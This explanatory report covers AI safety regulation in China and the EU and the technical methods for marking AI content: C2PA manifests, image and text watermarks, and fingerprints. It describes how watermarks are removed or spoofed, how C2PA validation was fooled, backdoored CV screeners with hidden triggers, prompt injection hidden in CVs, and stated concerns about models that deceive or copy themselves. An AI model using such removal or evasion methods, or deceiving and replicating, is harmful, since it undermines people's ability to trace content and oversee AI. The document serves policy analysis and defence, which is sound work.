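The Chinese word *anquan*, which appears in the titles of both documents, can mean safety or security. The English translation of GB/T 45654 mostly uses "safety", because the standard deals much more with accidents and unforeseen problems than with deliberate abuse or sabotage. Eight of the 31 risks it lists are classed as violations of core socialist values. They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, undermining national unity and harming the national image, along with terrorism, pornography and false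 information. The rest concern discrimination, commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

A truthful answer could therefore fail the test if an assessor thought it damaged China's image. A model also cannot pass by avoiding politics altogether, because the bank of questions it should answer includes some about China's political system, which it has to discuss in acceptable terms.

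None of this measures resistance to attack in the sense used in research on adversarial examples. The 2025 standard does cover attacks in more detail than its predecessor, TC260-003. Under TC260-003, providers had to watch for malicious inputs, and the examples given were injection and two ordinary network attacks. The 2025 standard lists injection, data theft and adversarial attacks, and requires regular checks for backdoors. But the assessor only confirms that the company has a detection plan and keeps records. The standard sets no maximum attack success rate or minimum number of attempts. A CV screener with a hidden trigger phrase could easily pass the data test, because every poisoned CV in its training data might be lawful.

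The most dangerous uses of AI get even less attention. The 2024 document told providers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it included no tests for these dangers. The list of 31 risks doesn't mention weapons or malware, although a catch-all entry for other illegal content could cover them.

### For and against fixed thresholds

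Fixed numbers make a company's obligations clear. An engineer can find out before filing whether a model meets the 90% rate, and an official can check the records without deciding what level of security is "appropriate". The same figures apply to a start-up and to Alibaba. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, which covers the later labelling standard, attributes the regulators' shift towards precise technical rules partly to companies' frustration with vague ones.

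The usual objection to such tests is that companies will train to them, and GB/T 45654 itself suggests doing so. It recommends that providers build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model and then test again, but it does not require them to keep those questions separate from those in the final assessment. A model could learn to handle 2,000 familiar questions and still answer badly when a user phrased one differently. Monthly updates help somewhat, but the company writes the new questions too. The score would be much more informative if officials tested models with questions the companies had never seen.

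The pass mark also applies to an average over risks of very different seriousness. If a bank of 2,000 questions had the minimum of 20 on privacy, a test of 1,000 would include about ten of them, and a model that violated privacy in all ten answers would lose only one percentage point. TC260-003 gives no reason for choosing 90% over 80% or 99%. The authorities have already dropped at least one numerical limit. Under the 2024 document, providers were to act against users who entered illegal or unhealthy material three times in a row or five times in a day, but the 2025 standard lets each provider set its own limit.

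The thresholds are useful for measuring whether a company has screened its data and taught its model the state's content rules. They would work less well as a test of resistance to attack, because an attacker looks for questions that the test bank doesn't include.

### Compulsory labels since September 2025

The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025, alongside a mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025. Together they made the general duties in the deep synthesis provisions specific. They require labels that people can see or hear where content might mislead the public, and hidden metadata in all AI-generated files.

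According to Geopolitechs' translation of the standard, pictures and videos must carry a label stating that AI generated or synthesised them, in letters at least 5% as high as the shortest side, or 54 pixels for a 1080 by 1920 video. On videos, the label must appear at the start and stay for at least two seconds. Text can carry a superscript "AI". Audio can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI".

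The metadata go in a field whose name includes "AIGC". The field records whether the content is AI-generated, who produced it, who distributed it, and an identification number from each. Watermarks are optional, as is the use of a reserved space to protect the record against tampering. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's technology bureau, explained these choices in an article that appears in English in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026). Yu calls watermarks robust but too complex for many small websites. To keep costs down, the metadata record only the latest platform to distribute a file, not the whole chain.

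Platforms must check the metadata of what people upload and sort it into three classes.

| What the platform finds | Notice to viewers | Value in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata identifying the content as AI-generated | It is AI-generated | 1 (confirmed) |
| No such metadata, but the uploader declares it | It may be AI-generated | 2 (possible) |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | Suspected of being AI-generated | 3 (suspected) |

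It is unclear how hard platforms must look for those traces. OCPL writes that they must actively detect AI content, while Yu writes that the system does not make detection mandatory because not every platform is capable of it. The measures require a notice when a platform detects something suspicious, but do not specify how often detection must succeed.

Users have to declare AI content when they post it. Nobody may maliciously remove, alter or forge a label, or supply tools for doing so. A large exception allows a provider to leave out the visible label if a user asks, as long as the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and the provider keeps logs for at least six months. The provider must still include the metadata. App stores have to check a generative app's labelling documents before they list it.

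### Enforcement in 2026

The labelling measures contain no penalties of their own and refer to other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law. Amendments to that law took effect in January 2026. They added provisions on AI and allow fines of up to 10 million yuan, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site.

Officials have announced much milder penalties in labelling cases. On 28 April 2026 the CAC named three ByteDance products, the video editor Jianying, the chat app Maoxiang and the image and video generator Jimeng AI, for failing to label AI content properly. AsiaOne's *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026) reports that authorities penalised the people responsible but gives no details. etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地網信部門查處多款字節AI產品，涉未落實生成合成內容標識要求* (2026) lists a summons, an order to correct the problem, a warning and strict treatment of those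 people, but does not mention a fine.

In September the regulator published ten enforcement cases, which Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) reproduces. Two concerned AI rules. A company in Sichuan ran a chat and image service inside WeChat with no visible labels, no hidden metadata and no proper security assessment, and officials took the service offline. A company in Jiangsu received a warning for connecting two websites to several large models without an assessment. Six of the other eight cases ended in fines, all for conventional failures such as weak passwords, stolen files or unlawful collection of personal data.

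The CAC also runs campaigns, but their totals are hard to interpret. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that, by early September 2026, one campaign against the misuse of AI had removed more than 5.61 million items and taken action against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign covered false information, impersonation, violence and harm to minors, so the totals do not show how many items merely lacked a label. Cui (2026), in *短视频内容标注不规范？*, reported on another campaign, which began in May and concerned labels on short videos. In about two months, platforms removed 241,000 videos and added or corrected labels about 1.275 million times. But all the examples that officials published were staged dramas, such as people posing as delivery riders with invented hardships, and Cui does not say that AI made any of them.

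The police pursue individual users. In August 2026 they publicised 14 cases of online rumours about businesses, several of which involved AI. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes two men who made fake videos of car crashes. A third falsely claimed that a carmaker's official video was AI-generated. Labels on synthetic content could not have prevented that claim. Most of those involved received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges. In November the CAC announced action against AI impersonation of public figures, according to China News Service's *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题* (2026).

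### How far companies and users comply

Official figures suggest that labelling is now routine, though they do not measure how much AI content went unlabelled. Yu reported that in the first four months, major AI services had labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content and major platforms had added notices to more than 220 million. Most chatbot answers never reach a public platform, so the gap between the two numbers does not by itself indicate failure. In a survey by the standards committee's secretariat, 76.4% of respondents had noticed more labels and 60% found them useful.

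OCPL reviewed the system after nearly ten months and found it much patchier. ByteDance's approach varied by product. One service explained the legal rules to users who wanted output without a visible label, while Jimeng AI sold such output to paying subscribers. Users could also buy tools that remove labels, or strip the metadata by taking a screenshot. In early June 2026, the reviewer still found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on WeChat and the social media platform Rednote. These came from one person's browsing rather than a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate how common unlabelled videos are.

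Platforms also mistake human work for AI output. Writers complained that Rednote and Weibo had flagged their own work, and some digital artists began to livestream their drawing to prove that they had done it themselves. Stricter detection would catch more unlabelled fakes but would probably also flag more human work. The authorities have not said what balance they want. GB 45438 sets the size of a label, but no Chinese standard in force sets an error rate for detection, so platforms decide for themselves. Rednote has gone further than the law requires because automated accounts threaten its appeal as a place to meet real people. It dealt with more than a million cases of AI-related misconduct between January and April 2026, most of them accounts run by AI.

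Filing is uneven too, because the provincial offices that oversee the assessments use the same numbers but differ in rigour. The labelling rules do not cover services aimed at other countries. ByteDance's overseas video generator, Seedance 2.0, omits the visible label by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN and post its videos at home.

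## How synthetic content is marked, and what the marks survive

The metadata that China requires in synthetic content are easily lost, and providers are not required to protect them against tampering. Watermarks address the loss, and cryptographic signatures address the tampering.

### Signed metadata, step by step

The main open standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. C2PA calls the signed record a manifest, and the public knows the technology as Content Credentials.

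Suppose someone asks an image generator for a picture of a flooded street. Under C2PA's specification, the generator's software does the following:

1. It writes a set of statements about the picture, called assertions. One of them must list what happened to the file, such as "created", and a field named digitalSourceType identifies the creator as an AI system.
2. It computes a hash of the file, a short number that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. It stores the hash in a second compulsory assertion, the "hard binding".
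3. It lists the assertions, with a hash of each, in a summary called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key. A certificate from an approved authority links the key to the company, and a separate time-stamping service can confirm the date.
5. It embeds the assertions, the claim and the signature in the image file.

A reader's software checks the record in the order set out in C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification. It finds the manifest and the claim, checks the signature, and then checks the time-stamp and whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. Next it checks the assertions, including the credentials of any older files used to make this one. Finally it hashes the picture again and compares the result with the hash in the hard binding. If a forger has altered a pixel, the two hashes differ. If the forger also rewrites the hard binding, the binding no longer matches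 the claim, and replacing the claim requires a new signature.

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed these statements and that nobody has changed the protected parts of the file since. It does not prove that the statements are true, and C2PA does not claim that it does.

The manifest is stored in the file with the image data, so an exact copy of the file keeps it. A screenshot loses the manifest because it creates a new file from the pixels on the screen. A program that resizes or compresses the picture also writes a new file, often without the manifest, and a manifest that was kept would no longer match the hash. People can do all of this without any bad intent, and some platforms also drop metadata from uploaded files.

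As *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out, a missing manifest would be suspicious only if all content, real and synthetic, normally carried one.

### Failures in the C2PA system

In September 2025 the photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the picture then passed validation as if the camera had taken it. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the camera's certificate in November.

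Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*) checked the picture months after the certificate was revoked. An Adobe tool still reported the signature as valid, another approved tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA's rules make checking for revoked certificates optional, partly to protect readers' privacy.

The same team found that an attacker could replace a file's time-stamp without detection. A signature may also leave parts of a file unprotected. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone leaves location data unprotected, so the team could insert a false location, which a validator then displayed. Credentials can also expire. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but failed validation a year later, although the file had not changed.

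C2PA (2025) had defended the design in an earlier white paper, noting that certificates of this type have been in use for over 30 years, that a trusted time-stamp keeps a credential valid after its certificate expires, and that a conformance programme holds products to security requirements. Golaszewski and colleagues accept that the underlying cryptography is sound, but object to how C2PA has put it together and to a conformance programme that relies largely on companies' own reports. Version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April, addressed none of the rest.

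These flaws matter most to people who want to prove that a photograph is real, such as journalists and courts. They matter less for marking AI output, because someone who wants to hide a picture's origin can remove the credential by taking a screenshot instead of forging one.

### Watermarks in images and sound

*SynthID-Image* (2025) describes an image watermarking system in which an encoder adds a faint pattern to the pixels after the image is generated, so the same encoder works with any generator. A decoder later looks for the pattern, and the system can abstain if the evidence is unclear. Other schemes add the pattern while the model generates the image. Audio watermarks similarly alter sound in ways too slight to hear.

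Detection is probabilistic. Suppose the pattern carries a 100-bit message. Decoding an unmarked picture is like tossing 100 coins, so about 50 bits will match the expected message by chance. If the detector requires at least 66 matches, fewer than one in 1,000 unmarked pictures will be wrongly flagged as marked. A marked picture will still be detected if compression corrupts up to 34 bits. A stricter threshold would cause fewer false alarms but tolerate less damage.

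Watermarks designed this way can survive ordinary compression, but they have done badly against skilled attackers. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) describes a competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which entrants tried to remove invisible watermarks while preserving image quality. Each of the two tracks had 300 watermarked images. In one track, entrants knew the watermarking method but not its settings, and in the other they knew nothing about the watermark. The organisers counted how many images a detector still recognised as watermarked, with its false-alarm rate fixed at 0.1%, and scored image quality separately.

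*Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) describes an attack that removed the marks from all 150 test images with little loss of quality. StegaStamp was built to survive printing and photographing, but it is a research method from 2020, so this rate doesn't carry over to current commercial watermarks. The team placed fifth out of 65 in a competition where entrants could check their scores up to five times a day on each track, and a real attacker may not get such feedback.

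In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) conclude that sophisticated attackers can still remove the best invisible watermarks from images and audio, and that novices can remove visible ones. They also warn that black-and-white images lack a robust watermarking technique.

Honest users can also destroy a watermark through ordinary editing. Many current image editors use diffusion models, which regenerate parts of a picture instead of just adjusting its pixels. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) recommends using this kind of editing to stress-test any signal in the content. A watermark that survives compression and cropping may still vanish when someone asks an AI editor to change the background. If that editor adds its own mark, the picture remains recognisable as AI-altered, but the link to the first generator is lost.

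### Fingerprints and logs

In fingerprinting, the provider computes a short identifier from each output and stores it in a database, leaving the file unchanged. Anyone with access to the database can later compute a suspicious file's identifier and look for a match. If the identifier is an ordinary hash, it matches only exact copies, but a "soft" hash, which describes a picture's general appearance, also matches slightly edited ones. Different pictures can have the same soft hash, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person review each match. They consider fingerprinting useful for investigators but too unreliable for automatic public notices.

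A provider can also log its outputs and search them for the disputed passage or picture. For text, logging has the advantage of covering short factual answers that no watermark could mark. But Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, object that the provider would have to store everyone's conversations with the model. Logs and fingerprints also work only while the company whose model made the content keeps them.

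### Marking text through word choice

A watermark can be added to a picture by adjusting some of its millions of pixel values, but a paragraph has only its words to adjust. C2PA version 2.3 extended manifests to plain text documents, but each manifest belongs to one document and can be lost when people copy passages out of it, as most do.

The usual method is to influence which words the model chooses. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking it at random according to the probabilities it gives every token in its vocabulary. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed a simple way to influence these picks. Before each token, the software uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software then raises the score of every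 green token by a fixed amount δ, which multiplies its odds against any red token by e^δ. Anyone who knows the rule can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens without access to the model.

With δ = 2, the odds of choosing a green word over a red one rise by a factor of about 7.4. If "quiet" and "silent" are equally likely and only "quiet" is green, the model writes "quiet" 88% of the time. If the model gives "Paris" a 99.9% probability as the capital of France and that word is red, it still writes "Paris" at least 99.3% of the time. Facts therefore carry almost no mark. Accuracy can also fall slightly, because in the worst case the model names a wrong city about seven times as often as before.

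To test a text, the detector compares the number of green tokens with what chance would produce:

z = (g − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

Here n is the number of tokens, g the number of green ones and γ the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The result z is the surplus of green tokens, measured in standard deviations. Take γ = 0.5 and a text of 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, of which 130 are green:

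z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

A text of 50 tokens with the same 65% share of green has 32.5 on average, so

z = (32.5 − 25) / √12.5 ≈ 2.1

The share of green tokens is the same, but the evidence is much weaker because short texts often reach that share by chance. Seven heads in ten coin tosses are likewise less surprising than 700 in 1,000.

Whoever runs the detector has to choose a threshold for z. A low threshold catches shorter texts but accuses more human writers.

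| Threshold | False alarms in a million human-written texts | Tokens needed at a 65% green share |
|---|---|---|
| z > 2 | about 23,000 | about 45 |
| z > 3 | about 1,350 | about 100 |
| z > 4 | about 32 | about 180 |
| z > 5 | about 0.3 | about 280 |

If no student had used AI, an education ministry that screened a million essays at z > 2 would still wrongly flag about 23,000. At z > 4 it would wrongly flag about 32, but it would miss many short watermarked answers.

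These figures assume ideal conditions. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the z test is an approximation and produces more false alarms in practice than theory predicts. Repetition can also cause false alarms. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name 20 times gains 20 green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

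Detecting a watermark in factual text takes more tokens. Suppose that in a passage of 200 tokens only 80 have plausible alternatives, and that 65% of those are green. Half of the other 120 will be green by chance. The total is 52 + 60 = 112, and z falls to 1.7. At that rate the passage would need about 1,100 tokens to reach z = 4. The same problem affects computer code, where a different word may break the program, and proofreading, where nearly all the words are the human author's.

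The method works well on text where the model has more choice of words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a small model continue news articles for 200 tokens, with δ = 2. On average 159.5 tokens were green, and the detector caught 98.4% of the texts at z > 4. Most of the texts it missed left the model little choice of words, often because the model was reproducing memorised text.

### SynthID-Text and its test on Gemini

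The green list changes the model's probabilities, and a company that sells answers may not want that. SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's method, can leave them unchanged on average. Dathathri and colleagues describe how it picks each token in a knockout tournament:

1. The software combines the last four tokens with a secret key to produce a random seed.
2. From the seed, it gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament.
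3. It draws candidates from the model's own probabilities. A tournament of three rounds has eight candidates, and a likely token may enter more than once.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair the one with the higher score for that round advances, and a random choice settles ties.
5. The final winner becomes the next token of the text.

A single round between two equally likely words, "quiet" and "silent", shows why this works. If only "quiet" scores 1, it wins three times in four, losing only when both candidates are "silent". In other contexts the scores favour "silent", so over all contexts each word still appears half the time. But the winning word has a score of 1 in 62.5% of cases, compared with 50% in unmarked text. If only one word is possible, both candidates are that word and the share stays at 50%.

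The detector needs the key but not the model. For a text of T tokens and a tournament of m rounds, it computes the average score

Score = (1/mT) Σₜ Σₗ gₗ(xₜ, rₜ)

where gₗ(xₜ, rₜ) is the score in round l of the token xₜ, given the seed rₜ. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, and marked text should average more. Dathathri and colleagues normally used 30 rounds, which gives more evidence per token, although each further round adds less. To avoid repetitive writing, the software leaves a token unmarked if the same four preceding tokens have already occurred in the response.

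In the live test, Google sent a random share of queries to a watermarked version of its Gemini chatbot and an equal number to an unwatermarked version. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test, human raters compared answers to 3,000 questions and saw no difference in quality. Watermarking slowed a small open model by 0.57%. Google then switched the watermark on for Gemini's users.

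The live test shows fairly well how marking the text affects users, but it did not measure how often Google could recognise a Gemini answer after someone had shortened or reworded it. The team measured detection on smaller open models, mostly at a false-alarm rate of 1%. That rate is acceptable for comparing methods, but it would wrongly flag 10,000 of every million human-written texts. A detector that declines to judge unclear cases does better, but it returns no answer for many short texts.

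More capable models may also be harder to mark. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to be more certain of the next word, and that training on human feedback can narrow their choices further. Anyone who runs an openly available model can also leave the watermark out.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company marks its text. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) took a published test that looks for a watermark's traces without the key and tried it on Claude Fable 5.1, whose text carries a version of SynthID-Text according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Ten versions of the test found no trace of a watermark. Desyatirikov showed on an open model that a small difference in how the software tracks repeated phrases can hide a fully active watermark from this test.

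A redesigned test found an unusual shift in Fable's word choices, absent from two sibling models. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, more often in some test conditions than in others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An unmarked open model also produced a shift just as large. The evidence for a real watermark became stronger when Anthropic began marking the siblings and one of them developed a similar shift. A regulator still needs Anthropic's key or detector to establish whether Fable's text is watermarked.

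### The impossibility argument

Light editing does little damage to the mark in a long text, though a more thorough attack can do more. For a strict version of the green-list scheme, where the model uses only green tokens, Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that an attacker who knew the lists and changed 200 of 1,000 tokens would still leave a z-score of about 6.3.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, set out to show that no watermark can resist every such attacker. They call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can erase it without clearly lowering the quality of the output. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

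- The attacker can judge whether one response to a prompt is as good as another.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes can lead to almost any other good response.

The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of the scheme. To keep false alarms on human writing rare, a detector must treat only a small fraction of all good responses as marked. Most good responses are therefore unmarked, and the proof shows that under the two assumptions the attacker can find one.

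In experiments on text from Llama 2, an open model from Meta, Zhang and colleagues reduced the average z score from 6.2 to 1.6 for a green-list scheme, from 8.2 to 1.5 for a variant and from 3.5 to 0.7 for a third scheme. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the originals only slightly better, with averages between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. However, these averages cover only the texts on which the attack worked.

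Whether the first assumption holds depends on the attacker's purpose, because the attack preserves the quality of a response but not its meaning. That doesn't matter to a student who needs any decent essay on the French Revolution, but it limits someone who wants to spread a particular false story. Dathathri and colleagues similarly note that paraphrasing weakens their watermark but usually changes the text a good deal. The second assumption fails if a prompt has only one good answer, but such a prompt leaves no room for a watermark anyway.

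Zhang and colleagues still see a use for weak watermarks, which survive copying and limited editing. These can help developers keep AI output out of training data, and they make cheating and disinformation harder. The researchers predicted that their assumptions would become easier to meet as models improved, and today's models are far better at judging and editing text than those of 2023. Lawmakers can reasonably require a mark that survives everyday handling, but a text watermark that no determined person can remove is probably not achievable.

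### Marks on genuine content

Forgers may also add a mark to a genuine recording to make it look fake. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack, a term they also use for making synthetic content pass as real.

Signed metadata is harder to forge than a watermark, because a forger needs a trusted key or a weakness like the one in Nikon's camera. But *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) reports that attackers can replace a file's manifest with one containing different claims, or craft a file that a database wrongly matches to a legitimate one, so that it inherits the legitimate file's history. A watermark has no signature of its own, and Young and colleagues do not count it as forgery-resistant. Dathathri and colleagues list "spoofing", in which someone makes other text look watermarked, among the unsolved problems of text watermarks.

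Journalists and platforms need a detector to check whether a file carries a mark, but making one public increases the risk of removal and forgery, because attackers can use it to test whether their attempts have worked. Young and colleagues therefore advise companies to add extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before opening their detectors to the public. A company can instead restrict access, but then most people have to take its word for the result.

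Accurate marks can also mislead. If a photographer removes a speck of dust with an AI tool, the software may correctly record the use of AI, and a platform may then show viewers a notice reading only "AI" on a photograph of a real event. Young and colleagues suggest showing which part of the picture changed. Text watermarks cannot give such detail, and Anthropic acknowledges that its own cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

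### Combining the marks

Since screenshots remove metadata and a watermark can hold only a little information, developers increasingly combine the two. The generator signs a manifest, stores a copy in an online database and puts an identifier in the watermark. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* explains that if the embedded manifest is lost, a reader's software can decode the watermark, look up the identifier and retrieve the stored copy. The database has to stay online for as long as anyone might want to check the file.

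Young and colleagues favour this combination, though Microsoft co-founded C2PA and has an interest in its success. According to The Decoder, they modelled 60 combinations of signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints under realistic attacks, and only 20 gave high-confidence results. All 20 relied on a valid manifest, either in the file or retrieved through a watermark. The count covers types of situation, so it does not mean that a third of real files could be verified.

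The two marks may also conflict. A picture could have an image generator's watermark but also a valid manifest, from a photo editor, that doesn't mention AI. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) treats this conflict as useful because it gives a reviewer a concrete reason to investigate. An automatic system still has to decide what to show viewers in the meantime.

| Technique | Content | What it proves | What defeats it in ordinary use |
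|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Images, video, audio, documents | The holder of a certain key signed these statements, and nobody has changed the protected parts since | Screenshots, resizing, re-encoding, copying a passage out of a document |
| Image, video or audio watermark | Most pictures, video and sound | The file very probably contains the pattern of a particular scheme | AI editing; lack of access to the right detector |
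| Text watermark | Prose of a few hundred tokens or more | A model using a certain key probably chose many of the words | Short, factual or proofread text; code; thorough rewriting |
| Fingerprint | Mainly images, video and audio | The file closely resembles one in a database | Larger edits, chance matches, files that nobody registered |
| Log | Any output of one provider | The provider's system produced matching content | Rewriting, deleted records, output from another provider |

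## The EU robustness and cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems, 2021 to 2026

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as CV screeners, to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Unlike China's chatbot standard, which limits the share of bad answers, the Act sets no such figure and leaves the engineering detail to harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies writing those standards, have not finished the ones on robustness and cybersecurity. Partly because of this delay, EU legislators postponed the requirement in July 2026, less than a month before it was due to take effect, to December 2027 at the earliest.

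### From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 text

The Act separates accidents from attacks, but the Commission's advisers at first grouped them together. Nolte and colleagues trace Article 15 to ethics guidelines that an expert group appointed by the Commission published in 2019. The group placed resilience against attacks under "technical robustness and safety" and did not mention cybersecurity. A 2020 Commission white paper kept attacks under robustness and accuracy. The Commission moved them to cybersecurity in its April 2021 proposal for the Act, although Recital 27 of the final text still treats resistance to tampering as part of technical robustness.

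The Commission had also considered whether such a rule was necessary, since companies already have to make their products work to sell them. It concluded in its impact assessment that the rule would force substandard companies to improve their procedures.

Parliament and the Council made the text stricter during the negotiations. The 2021 draft required systems to be "resilient" to errors, and the 2024 Act requires them to be "as resilient as possible". The draft named data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws, and the Act added model poisoning and attacks on confidentiality. The Act also requires measures to detect, respond to and resolve attacks, while the draft required only measures to prevent and control them.

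### The five paragraphs of Article 15

Under the general duty in paragraph 1, a high-risk system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform "consistently" in all three throughout its lifecycle. The Act defines neither "consistently" nor "lifecycle". Any model's accuracy varies a little with the data it receives, so someone has to decide how much variation is acceptable, as Nolte and colleagues point out.

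Under paragraph 2, the Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Paragraph 3 requires providers to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used to measure it, in the instructions for use. They choose those metrics themselves, and the choice also affects how robust a system appears, because engineers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy when conditions change.

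Suppose the CV screener grades 1,000 CVs, of which 50 come from strong candidates. It grades 960 correctly when the files are clean, including 40 of the 50. When the same CVs are poorly scanned, it grades 945 correctly but recognises only 20 of the strong candidates. Overall accuracy has fallen by only 1.5 percentage points, so the system looks robust, but the share of strong candidates it finds has fallen from 80% to 40%. Nolte and colleagues call the choice of a flattering metric "robustness hacking" and want standards to specify how providers should choose metrics.

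Paragraph 4 requires providers to take technical and organisational measures against accidental "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings. They may use redundancy, such as a backup system. For the screener, likely causes of these problems include bad scans, new CV templates and job titles that did not exist when the vendor collected its training data.

Providers of systems that keep learning after sale must also eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, because the systems' outputs can influence the data they later learn from. If the screener gives low grades to graduates of one college, recruiters will rarely interview them. If the vendor then retrains the model on the recruiters' decisions, the model learns that these graduates rarely succeed. Feedback loops can also arise in a system that never retrains, for instance if applicants learn what earns a high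 grade and change how they write their CVs. Nolte and colleagues argue that the general duty in paragraph 1 may oblige the provider to deal with these loops too.

Paragraph 5 covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter the system's use, outputs or performance. The provider's technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. "Where appropriate", they must include measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples (also called model evasion), confidentiality attacks such as training data extraction, and model flaws.

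### Where the wording is unclear

The Act seems to set two levels of robustness. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level, while paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to accidents. Nolte and colleagues read "appropriate" as the general principle and "as resilient as possible" as what that principle means for accidents. Since paragraph 5 requires only that systems be "resilient" to attacks, they conclude that the duty is stricter for accidents. They reason that a provider can influence most accidental causes of failure but has less control over attackers, who adapt.

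This reading fits the wording, though it would mean that the vendor must guard more carefully against a bad scan than against a cheating applicant. In practice the difference may be small, because both duties require providers to consider the system's purpose and the state of the art. Other articles also let providers balance the requirements against each other and leave an acceptable level of residual risk.

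The phrase "where appropriate" could allow a provider to skip a measure it does not need, such as poisoning detection if it trains its model only once, on checked records. Nolte and colleagues argue that the phrase also obliges a provider to assess the training data, the pre-trained components, the model and its inputs separately, and then combine the results into a judgement on the whole system. Most research on robustness tests models alone, but the Act regulates whole systems, so a provider could comply with a model that is vulnerable to misleading text, provided that another component filters that text out.

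The term "model flaws" has no established meaning in machine learning. In software, a flaw is usually a programmer's mistake, but Article 15 uses the term at the end of a list of attacks that work on correctly built models. Nolte and colleagues propose reading it as any flaw that lets someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. To identify those vulnerabilities, they suggest imagining fixed, human-written rules in place of the model. If the vulnerability would disappear, it is specific to AI.

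Under this test, a hidden instruction in a CV exploits an AI-specific vulnerability because it has no effect on a keyword filter. Most of the hidden content in hireEZ's CVs was lists of skills, which do not meet the test because they fool a keyword filter as well as they fool a model. The vendor would still have to consider such lists, because the opening of paragraph 5 covers system vulnerabilities in general.

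### The draft cybersecurity standard

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission requested the first standards from them in 2023, with a deadline of 30 April 2025, and revised the request in 2025 to match the final Act. The draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, reached public enquiry on 7 May 2026, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote.

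The draft covers only AI-specific risks and leaves matters such as server and password security to conventional standards. Some of its definitions settle points that the Act leaves open. Data poisoning, for example, includes tampering with data that a system looks up while in use. The Act does not mention prompt injection, but the draft defines both the direct and the indirect form, so an instruction hidden in a CV is clearly included. The draft is less clear about whether an unexploited weakness counts as a model flaw, because it defines a flaw as a weakness that someone exploits but adds in a note that flaws exist independently of attacks.

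Under the procedure outlined in the draft's table of contents, a provider first describes the system's circumstances and the assets that need protection, then identifies vulnerabilities, threats and risks, decides which risks to accept, and selects measures. For each of the five items in Article 15(5), the draft has separate headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling the problem. It also has a heading for threats to generative models. After selecting measures, the provider tests the system and documents the results.

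The testing clause covers resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality, red teaming and the events during a system's life that call for a new test. One heading covers how much knowledge the tester should assume an attacker has. This assumption can determine the result, as Athalye and colleagues showed with adaptive attacks on image defences.

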